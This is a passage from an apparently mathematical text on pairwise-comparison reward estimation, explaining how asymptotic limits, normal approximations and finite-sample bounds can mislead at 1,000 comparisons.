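A limit at a fixed parameter does not bound the gap at the worst parameter for a given sample size. In the two-response problem, $\sqrt n$ times the greedy policy's expected gap tends to zero for every fixed $\Delta$, but its largest value over all $\Delta$ is about 0.34 at every large $n$. A developer who doesn't know $\Delta$ therefore cannot conclude from the limit that 1,000 comparisons are enough to keep the scaled gap near zero, since the number needed grows without limit as $\Delta$ approaches zero.

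The limiting law of the regularised gap can also be misleading when $\beta$ is small. For two equally good responses, it gives a mean gap of $1/(2\beta n)$, which is 0.05 at $\beta=0.01$ and $n=1{,}000$, but no policy in this problem can have a regularised gap above $\beta\log2=0.007$. The quadratic approximation requires reward errors much smaller than $\beta$, and here the standard error is six times $\beta$. The finite-sample analysis has a threshold of order $d/\beta^2$, or 10,000 comparisons in this case, which indicates that 1,000 is too few.

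Normal approximations are least reliable for very small probabilities. At $\Delta=1$, the exact probability that the better response loses at least half of 1,000 comparisons, counting an even split as half a mistake, is about $2\times10^{-54}$. The normal approximation overstates it by a factor of about three billion. Both probabilities are negligible here, but the discrepancy matters for predicting an exponential rate, which depends on these small probabilities.

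A finite-sample bound makes a poor confidence interval. Take $\Delta=1$ and $n=1{,}000$ again, and suppose that before seeing any labels, the developer knows only that the reward difference is between −5 and 5. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of the estimate plus or minus 0.14. Lemma 3.1 with its constant set to 1 and $\lambda=0$ gives plus or minus 9.5, which covers the entire range from −5 to 5.
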